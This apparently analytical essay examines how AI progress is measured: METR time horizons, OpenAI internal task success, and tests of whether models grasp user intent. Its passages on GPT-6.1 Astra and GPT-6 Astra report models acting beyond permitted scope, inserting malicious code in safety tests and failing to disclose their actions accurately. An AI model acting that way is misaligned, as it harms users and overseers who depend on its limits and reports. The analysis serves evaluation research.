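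A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A model with this horizon may have much more or less than an even chance on any particular two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

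### How precise the horizons are

METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The first five rows below come from that release. In March, METR corrected an error that affected its figures. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
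| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

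In a January post for METR (2026) about the method's limits, one of its main authors wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores, but he still saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. For example, METR's method ignores failed human attempts, although giving up after six hours suggests the task may take longer. Including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time, which is how long the leading models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every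 human time is too short by the same factor, the trend line shifts but keeps the same slope. The slope would change if METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

Changing the tasks has a larger effect. For models released since the start of 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on METR's old task set and 89 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

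Treating every doubling as equal is also a problem. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was past its end, so the seventeenfold difference between them probably exaggerates how much models improved.

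### The November update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks where a program can check the result.

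Adding long tasks is expensive. If METR wants three successful human times for a 40-hour task, it has to pay for at least 120 hours of skilled work, and more if anyone fails, to add one point to the curve. Estimating the time is cheaper, but then the horizon depends on a guess about how long the task would take, because nobody has done it.

METR also included more open-ended tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's wording is the better guide because it shows that the models have improved a great deal and are now close to acceptable, whereas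 "none useful" suggests that nothing has changed. Even so, a borderline design may save a researcher little time, since someone has to read it carefully to judge whether it is good enough.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task complements the first because its output is short. Models fail it by rating a bad argument too highly or missing what is good about another, not by giving up or making a mistake nine hours in.

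These results fit how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning relies on automatic checks, and a program can check whether code passes its tests much more easily than whether a research question is worth asking. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Judges may disagree about quality, and their standards may rise as they get used to better models, so ratings could stay flat even as models improve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

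### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how often their models complete tasks that employees need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives the most detailed figures so far, which cover tasks from the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

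Success rates varied widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents still had trouble with research judgement and with planning experiments. They often needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people much effort to correct.

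The gain can't be credited to one model, because OpenAI released several between March and October, including GPT-5.5, and its researchers also spent much more on running agents. The median researcher's daily use, at list prices, rose from about $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. The tasks may also have changed, as employees learned which jobs were worth delegating or tried harder ones. To test Brockman's claim, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same internal tasks with the same budget.

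We can get rough time horizons from these figures by placing each success rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (170 and 339 minutes) and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

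On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 89 days but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

The 80% column is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. The January post for METR describes the same weakness in METR's own 80% horizons. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if results on easy tasks stay the same. The Decoder's conclusion that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks" may therefore partly reflect the shape of the curve.

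### Naam's comparison

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He used the success rates by task length that OpenAI and Google had published to find the length at which their models succeed 80% of the time. It was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

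Naam estimated the benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimates were roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on benchmark tasks of six to nine hours therefore does equally well only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes in the other setting.

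Part of the gap comes from the definition of human time. METR's professionals are skilled but new to each task, and METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who works on the same code every day can be much faster, and Naam cites an estimate of up to ten times. If they were ten times faster, the gaps would shrink to factors of about 3 and 4. An eight-hour task in METR's set could take an OpenAI researcher one hour, and the two companies' figures would then contradict METR's less strongly than the ratios suggest.

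The benchmark estimates are also projections, not measurements. A five-point error in a model's index score would double or halve the projected horizon, and the rule may not hold for models stronger than those used to derive it.

An 80% standard is especially sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect model reaches only 80%, however short the tasks are. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but employees give agents requests that rest on a wrong assumption or need a file the agent can't open. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he reports that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions much.

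However, the adjustment treats impossible and ambiguous tasks alike. It makes sense not to count impossible tasks against the model, because nobody can do them. But given an ambiguous task, a good colleague would often work out what the researcher meant or ask. Leaving out failures on ambiguous tasks makes the comparison with METR fairer, but it also leaves out much of what "less guidance" is supposed to mean.

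A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. If models are 33 times behind their benchmark horizons, they need about five doublings to catch up, or some 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam infers that the gap is growing from the slow rise of OpenAI's 80% horizon. The rough estimates above show the same slow rise, but they also show the 50% horizon growing at a pace much closer to METR's. So the gap grows quickly at 80% and slowly at 50%, and the 80% figure is the less certain of the two. Google published data for only one period, which can't show a trend.

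The data still count against using METR's chart to forecast what a model can do at work, even though they come from companies with a strong incentive to make their agents succeed and concern AI research, where models should be relatively strong. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### Finishing a task and knowing what the task is

The simplest objection to the time horizon is that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a chart based on it can't show whether a model is reliable. METR agrees that tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon aren't necessarily safe to delegate to it. But a stricter standard is hard to measure. The January post estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty,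 because if 2% were, a model that solved every sound task would still have a 99% horizon of zero.

A second objection is that the tasks differ from much real work, as METR's researchers had noted themselves. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave less room for value judgements. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, they seldom require careful use of a scarce resource, and few of them penalize a single mistake heavily. Lee adds that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change during a project. Witkin draws on METR's list in *Against the METR graph* and claims that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace office workers. That is too strong, because software work is a large part of what these models are sold for.

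A long task with complete instructions mainly tests persistence and reliability. The model has to keep track of its plan, notice its own errors, and keep going until the work is done. Suppose a company wants to translate a program into another programming language, and 2,000 automatic tests specify exactly how the new version has to behave. This might take a person three months, but the model never has to work out what the company wants, because it can run the tests whenever it is unsure.

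An unclear task, even a short one, also tests whether the model chooses the right goal. For example, a manager might write, "Our sign-up page is losing people, can you fix it?" The fix might take ten minutes once someone notices that the form rejects foreign phone numbers. A model could spend hours redesigning the page without making a programming error and still leave that problem in place.

METR's horizon covers only the first ability, by design. Its tasks are well specified so that they are fair to both people and models, and none in the set discussed in the January post involves a conversation with a person. The post raises the question of what a three-year horizon would mean. The model might complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none, and no task in the set distinguishes the two.

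Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less guidance either. According to the same post, a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If one agent needs ten corrections of three minutes each and its successor needs five of ten minutes each, the successor interrupts less but takes 50 minutes of someone's time instead of 30. A better measure would be total human time per successful task, including time spent writing instructions, answering questions, checking the result and repairing it.

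### One set of tasks at several levels of detail

An experiment could separate the two abilities by giving models three versions of each task, with different amounts of instruction. The full version would specify the result and how to check it. The middle version would give the goal and the background. The brief version would be one or two sentences, and the model would have to find everything else in the project's files. All three versions would use the same scoring, which the model wouldn't see.

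If a model that finds the right goal then does as well as one that was told it, the chance of success on a brief request is

$$P(\text{success, brief}) = P(\text{right goal}) \times P(\text{success, full})$$

The table shows invented results for an old model and two possible successors.

| Model | Full instructions | Brief request | Implied chance of finding the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 30% | 50% |
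| Successor A | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Successor B | 60% | 50% | 83% |

Both successors do better than the old model on brief requests, so a company could truthfully advertise either one as needing less guidance. But successor A is better only at carrying out the work, and it misunderstands requests as often as the old model did. Successor B is much better at working out the goal but carries out the work no more reliably. A time horizon based on tasks with full instructions would show a gain for A and none for B.

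The tasks should also vary in length, because how long a model can work may interact with how little guidance it needs. A model that misreads a ten-minute request wastes ten minutes. On a longer task, it may find evidence of its mistake and change course, or it may build eight hours of work on the wrong assumption. Comparing short and long tasks at each level of detail in the instructions would show which happens more often.

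Skilled newcomers should attempt the brief versions too, with the same files. If they can't work out what the request means, the information isn't there, and a model that succeeds has guessed. In half of the runs, the model could be allowed to ask questions of a person who knows the answer, with the time spent answering counted as guidance. Otherwise the experiment would penalise a model for asking when asking is sensible.

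The set would have to be fairly large. With 60 tasks and one attempt at each, the 10-point difference between the old model and successor A on brief requests would have a margin of error of about 17 points, treating the two results as independent. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the margin somewhat, and a few hundred tasks would probably be enough. METR's existing set is already that large, with 228 tasks. The versions share their scoring programs, so most of the extra work would be writing the requests.

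## Does it understand what the user wants?

In September 2026, OpenAI repeated its claim about intent, saying that GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at understanding what users mean. Users could therefore hand over tasks with more confidence that it would keep to their limits and not misread their aim. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, relays the claim and adds that Astra was supposed to judge the boundaries of a task better. A model could improve at one of these skills and not the others, so a test has to measure each separately.

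### Four abilities

Suppose the owner of a small software business writes to a model that can read her files and send email: "Tell our customers about the new prices." The model needs four abilities to do this well.

| Ability | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring an unstated goal | The email explains what changes for each customer, because the owner wants them to stay | The email announces the increase and nothing else |
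| Noticing missing information and asking | The model finds no start date in the files and asks for it | It makes up a plausible date |
| Respecting unstated limits | It shows her a draft before writing to 4,000 people | It sends the email at once, with a discount she never approved |
| Updating as the user reveals more | When she mentions that schools have fixed contracts, it takes them off the list and cancels their reminders | It adds a line about schools and sends it to everyone |

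These abilities can conflict. A model that asks about everything will rarely break a limit, but it will be tiresome to use and may never have to infer anything. A model that infers goals very well may be so confident in its guesses that it stops asking. A single score for "understanding intent" would hide these differences.

### Knowing what is meant and acting on it

Each ability also has two parts, because a model can interpret a request correctly and still do something else. The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 and shelved in late September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026)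 reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model also failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

These failures have several possible explanations. The model may not have recognised that it needed permission. It may have recognised this but given more weight to finishing the job. Or it may have understood the limit at the start and lost track of it hours later. The user sees the same result in each case, but the remedies differ. A model that doesn't recognise limits needs to learn what people consider off limits, whereas one that recognises and ignores them needs different training rewards. The press accounts give no failure rates and describe no individual task, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

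Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop when a task gets difficult, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to balance persistence against unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. This suggests that the model's priorities were at least part of the problem.

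But persistence can also raise the number of violations simply by bringing the model to more limits. Suppose an older model gives up early, reaches a limit in 20 of 100 tasks and crosses it in 10. Its successor reaches a limit in 60 of 100 tasks and crosses it in 18. The successor crosses more limits in total, but only 30% of those it reaches, compared with 50% for the older model. A fair test would include both figures, since the total matters to the people affected and the rate shows whether the model has become more or less likely to cross a limit it reaches.

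The evidence is more direct for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK's AISI tested it in simulated networks and found that it sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* lists some of the reasons the model gave, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In those runs the model had identified the limit but didn't follow it. In some tests it continued even after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits.

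AISI also counted how often each model got malicious code into software that others rely on, an attack nobody had asked for. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. This counts against OpenAI's claim that Astra keeps to limits better, because a user who sets a limit needs the model to keep to it however capable it is. But completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and GPT-5.5 may have tried and failed. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have noticed that the networks were simulated.

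One way to separate the two parts is to question the model as well as watch it. Suppose there are 100 tasks in which the user would want to be consulted before a certain step. In a separate conversation, the model reads the same files and is asked whether the step needs permission. It correctly says yes in 95 cases. When it does the work, it takes the step without asking in 20. It can have misjudged at most five of those 20, so in at least 15 it took the step even though it could recognise, when asked, that it needed permission. Even in those cases, the model may have overlooked the limit rather than ignored it, because no question drew its attention to the limit during the work.

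### When asking is worth the trouble

Whether a model should ask depends on how sure it is and on what a mistake would cost. In the example, "our customers" might mean only paying subscribers, or it might include people on a free trial. Say that the first reading has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. A right guess is worth 10 to the owner, a wrong one costs her 20, and a question costs 2 because it interrupts her. Then

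$$\text{guess} = 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1, \qquad \text{ask} = 10 - 2 = 8$$

The model should ask. If it were 95% sure of one reading, guessing would be worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 20 = 8.5$, and it should guess. Asking and guessing are equally good when it is about 93% sure.

| Probability of the likelier reading | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
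| 0.5 | −5 | 8 | Ask |
| 0.7 | 1 | 8 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 8 | Guess |

Asking is better when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, is greater than the value lost by asking. With a 0.7 chance of guessing right, that product is $0.3 \times 30 = 9$, which is above 2. If the model were only writing a draft, a wrong guess might still leave the owner with something worth 5. Guessing would then be worth 8.5, compared with 8 for asking. At this level of uncertainty, asking is therefore better before sending an email but not before drafting one.

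The calculation assumes that the owner knows the answer and that the model's probabilities are right. An overconfident model that gives the likelier reading a probability of 0.95 when it is really 0.7 will guess, because it calculates an average result of 8.5 when the true average is 1. The model can also look for the answer itself. If searching the owner's old emails would raise the probability of one reading or the other to 0.95, and the search itself subtracts less than 0.5 from the result, searching and then guessing is better than asking.

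So the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of its understanding. *EAU* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, includes tests in which the opening request always leaves something out, so the agent has to keep choosing between asking and acting. That is the right choice to test, but if every request is incomplete, a model can learn that asking is always sensible at the start. A test of judgement also needs complete requests, where a question only wastes the user's time.

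Two studies from 2025 show that a model that can solve a problem may still fail to ask the right question when information is missing. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang gave models reasoning problems that each lacked one fact and had them pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only about 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact.

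The other study, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, used real reports of software faults. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues compared how well models did with the full report, with a vague summary, and with the same summary plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Interacting with the user improved results by up to 74% over the summary alone. But the models had trouble telling a vague report from a complete one, so many didn't ask questions unless prompted.

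### An answer key for what someone wants

A mathematics test has an answer key, but whether the price email is right depends on what the owner wants, and she may not know that yet. She may not have thought about trial users until the model asks. She may also change her mind when she sees the draft and realises that the increase looks steep, so an email that matched her earlier wishes no longer does.

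*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three traits of real requests: people start before they know what they want, work it out as they go along, and often express it indirectly. Because of the first two, there may be no right answer yet when the model starts work. If testers mark the model against what the user wanted at the end, they penalise it for failing to predict a change of mind. The model can also influence what the user wants, because someone who sees a competent first version may come to want that version.

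Testers therefore need a stand-in for what the user wants. The simplest is a specification that they write in advance and hide from the model. *UserBench* does this for travel planning. It tells the model about a trip and a general need, such as a flight and a hotel, but not the user's preferences. The model can search for options, talk to a simulated user, or make its choice. When it asks about something relevant, the user reveals a preference indirectly. For example, a user who wants direct flights might mention a packed schedule. If the conversation makes no progress, the user eventually volunteers a preference. The model gets 1 point for the best option, judged on price as well as preferences, 0.8 for any other option that meets every preference, and 0 otherwise.

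On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. The table shows results for three of the strongest models in 2025, first when they could give only one choice for each part of the trip, and then when they could give several and only the best one counted.

| Model | Score, one choice | Preferences revealed | Score, several choices | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
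| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |

When allowed several choices, GPT-4o more than doubled its score but learned roughly half as much about the user. It did better by covering more possibilities rather than by understanding the user better. A test that scores the best of several answers can therefore show a large gain in understanding intent when there is none.

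Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most preferences in both conditions but scored slightly below the other two. Qian and colleagues take this as a gap between understanding preferences and using them to decide, another example of the distinction between knowing and acting. The difference with one choice is only about 0.02, which is weak evidence that Claude was worse at choosing but better evidence that drawing out more preferences doesn't guarantee a better choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash's questions were about as relevant as those of the stronger models, but it asked too few.

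A hidden specification makes scoring easy, but real users' wishes are less tidy. The *UserBench* traveller has a complete set of preferences from the start and never changes them. *UserBench* also combines these preferences at random. In real life, someone who mentions a baby probably wants a quiet room, and a perceptive assistant would infer it. Random combinations remove such connections, so the test measures asking questions and interpreting hints more than inferring a goal from the circumstances.

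Testing the fourth ability, updating, requires giving the model information in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Average performance across 15 models fell by 39%. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they scored close to how they had with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the fall.

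The decline was mostly in reliability rather than ability. The models' best runs on a task were only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. In a typical failure, a model answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept those assumptions when later messages contradicted them. The specification is a strength of this test because the final message completes a request with a known answer. But the test covers only users who add details, not those who see the result and then change their minds about what they want.

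These models are all older than GPT-5.5, so the results don't show how well current models do. The designs are still useful, because running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through the same conversations would show whether the newer model updates better, which OpenAI's launch results don't show.

### Simulated users and people

In most of these tests, a language model simulates the user. It is cheap to run, can continue through long conversations, and can hold the same conversation with every model being tested. The best-studied example is tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The simulated customer gets written instructions, the agent has to follow company policy, and a program checks whether the final state of the database matches the expected one.

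*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 points is larger than many gains between one model and its successor.

They then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had completed in all five trial runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had failed in all five, so its average success in the simulation was about 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the typical gap at each level was about 15 points. These gaps went in opposite directions and mostly cancelled out in the average. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the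 time on tasks it had always failed in the simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five runs.

Some of this pattern may be chance, because with only five runs per task, an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain by chance. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Anyone claiming that a model understands its users better should therefore specify which users.

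*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows more clearly how simulated customers differ from real ones. It had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% when GPT-4o played the customer. Someone returning a parcel might begin by giving only a first name, whereas a simulator tends to give the full name, email address and order number at once.

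A simulated customer who volunteers everything matters more in a test of intent than in most other tests, because the agent has nothing left to infer or ask. This inflates scores, but it may also hide a real improvement, since a model that is better at drawing out information gains no advantage, so correcting every score by the same amount wouldn't solve the problem.

*UserProxyBench* (2026) checks for this by scoring the simulated user separately from the agent. In one of its examples, the customer gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test. It also finds that the simulators' most common failure hardly shows in the agent's score, so a tester who looks only at that score won't notice it. But the benchmark measures whether a simulator follows its instructions, and a simulator could do that perfectly without behaving like a real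 customer.

More capable models don't always simulate users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of realism into an index from 0 to 100, and outside the GPT family, a model's general ability didn't reliably predict its score. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. A prompt based on the researchers' findings made some of the simulator's behaviours more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. That trial covered only 50 tasks, so a better prompt may still help.

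They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking holds. This is affordable and would be enough for most claims that one model beats another. However, the participants were playing customers whose wishes someone else had written down and did not want refunds themselves, so even the human results rely on a hidden specification.

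### The user's verdict

An alternative is to let users judge the result. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task and compared their answers with those of an automatic scoring program. Of the runs that the program marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of the runs it marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore about as likely to judge a run successful when the program had marked it a failure as when it had marked it a success.

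The program was sometimes wrong. Later audits found faults in the tasks, and a strict comparison of databases can reject a solution that a customer would be happy with. But the customer can also be wrong, because they can't see the database. If the agent says it has issued a refund and hasn't, the customer will leave satisfied, while a database comparison would reveal the error.

Acceptance is even less reliable when the work is hard to check. The earlier model that always picks the likelier reading of "our customers" is right 70% of the time. If the owner overlooks half of its mistakes, she will accept 85% of its work. If a successor was also right 70% of the time but explained its choices more persuasively, so that she overlooked two thirds of its mistakes, she would accept 90% of its work even though it understood her no better. Misleading reports like those of GPT-6.1 Astra would have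 the same effect. People also accept results they don't quite want because asking for changes takes effort, and reject good ones because they have changed their minds.

Testers learn more from acceptance if they wait. They could ask the owner a week later, when customers have replied, whether the email did what she wanted. By then she knows about mistakes she missed at first, although she may also blame the model for events it couldn't have foreseen.

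### What OpenAI's evidence measures

OpenAI's main numerical evidence that GPT-5.5 grasps intent is its score of 98.0% on Tau2-bench Telecom. Beneath the result, OpenAI wrote that the new model "understands the intent of the task better". *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark as a successor to tau-bench in which the simulated customer can act as well as talk. The customer has a simulated phone that the agent can't operate, so the agent has to guide them through steps such as turning off airplane mode.

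The score is real progress. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49%. Dealing with a user was a large part of the difficulty. When the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points higher. A model that scores 98.0% is evidently good at giving instructions and following up on the answers.

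However, the agent has little to learn about what the customer wants. All 114 tasks come from three requests: the phone has no service, mobile data doesn't work, or picture messages won't send. The customer says which one, and the agent has a policy document with procedures for each. The agent has to find out what is wrong with the phone, and a program checks only whether the phone works. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice, where the expert has to work out how the novice pictures the problem. This limitation bears directly on OpenAI's claim.

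The designers did give some customers a personality. One is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked, so she should volunteer less than the users in other simulators. Agents tended to do worse with her than with a more confident office administrator. But they did about as badly, or worse, when the simulated customer had no personality, so the effect isn't simply about patience with a confused user.

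The test is also close to saturated. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is equivalent to about six of the 114 tasks, and its remaining failures to about two. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer, as did Barres and colleagues, who checked 50 telecom conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated customer in eight. In three of those, the errors made the task impossible to complete. Errors were much more common in the shop and airline tasks, at 40% and 47% of conversations, but even the telecom rate is high enough that simulator errors may account for some or all of GPT-5.5's remaining failures.

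GDPval is even weaker evidence. OpenAI begins its account of GPT-5.5's office work by crediting the model's better understanding of intent, and the first benchmark result it gives there is the GDPval score. But OpenAI says GDPval tests "well-specified knowledge work". The more completely a task is specified, the less it can show about what a model does when the user leaves something out. OpenAI's later statement that GPT-6.2 Astra follows users' templates more closely is also weak evidence, because a template is a stated requirement.

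GPT-5.5 may well be better at understanding what its users want, as testers said, and none of this shows otherwise. But OpenAI's benchmark results would have been much the same if the model were only better at carrying out instructions.

### The same words in different contexts

Above all, a model should not be able to pass a test of intent by always picking the most common reading. In the pricing example, a model that always takes "our customers" to mean paying subscribers will be right 70% of the time without looking at any files. If its successor scores 75%, it may understand users slightly better, or it may have learned more about what people usually mean.

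To separate the two, a test can give the model the same request twice, with surrounding files that support different readings. In one version, the new price list covers only renewals, so the email should go to subscribers. In the other, according to a note beside the prices, people on a free trial will pay the new rate when it ends, so they should get the email too. The model gets credit only if it is right in both versions.

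| Strategy | Requests as common as in real life | Both contexts right |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the commonest reading | 70% | 0% |
| Pick it 70% of the time, ignoring the context | 58% | 21% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Read each context correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 81% |

The first strategy drops from 70% to zero, because it gets exactly one version of each pair right. No strategy that ignores the context can exceed 25%, so a score well above 25% shows that the model uses the context. However, the score no longer estimates how often real users will be satisfied, because the rarer reading counts as much as the common one. A developer would therefore need to report both columns.

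A third version would include a price list that fits either reading, so the model should ask before it sends anything. A model then couldn't pass all three versions by always asking or by never asking. The same method can test the other abilities. For limits, one version could include a message from the owner letting the model send announcements without checking with her, and the other could include her complaint about an email that went out unapproved. For updating, two conversations could be identical until the last message.

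Each version can also run in two forms, one where the model says what the owner wants and one where it does the work. If a new model improves only at saying what the owner wants, it knows more but doesn't act on it. If it improves only at doing the work, it may already have known what people meant and become better at acting on it, as might happen after training against the failures of GPT-6.1 Astra.

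People who know the business should read both versions of each pair before the test, and the testers should drop any pair on which those readers disagree. The clues should also vary, or a model could learn that the word "trial" always changes the answer. With 200 pairs, a rise from 60% to 70% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be just large enough to detect, since the margin of error would be about 9 points, treating the two results as independent.

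## What users' impressions can show

Much of OpenAI's case for GPT-5.5 rested on what people said after trying it. Nearly 200 partners used the model before its release, and OpenAI published several of their accounts on the launch page. The most useful is from Dan Shipper, who runs Every, a company that reviews AI models and makes software. After launching an app, he had spent days on a bug before one of his best engineers rewrote part of the system. To test GPT-5.5, Shipper went back to the broken version and checked whether the model would produce the same kind of rewrite. It did, although GPT-5.4 had not.

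This is better evidence than most testimonials. Both models worked on the same real problem, and the engineer had settled on an answer before either model started. The problem also required judging whether to patch the code or replace it, which few benchmarks test.

### One bug, two models

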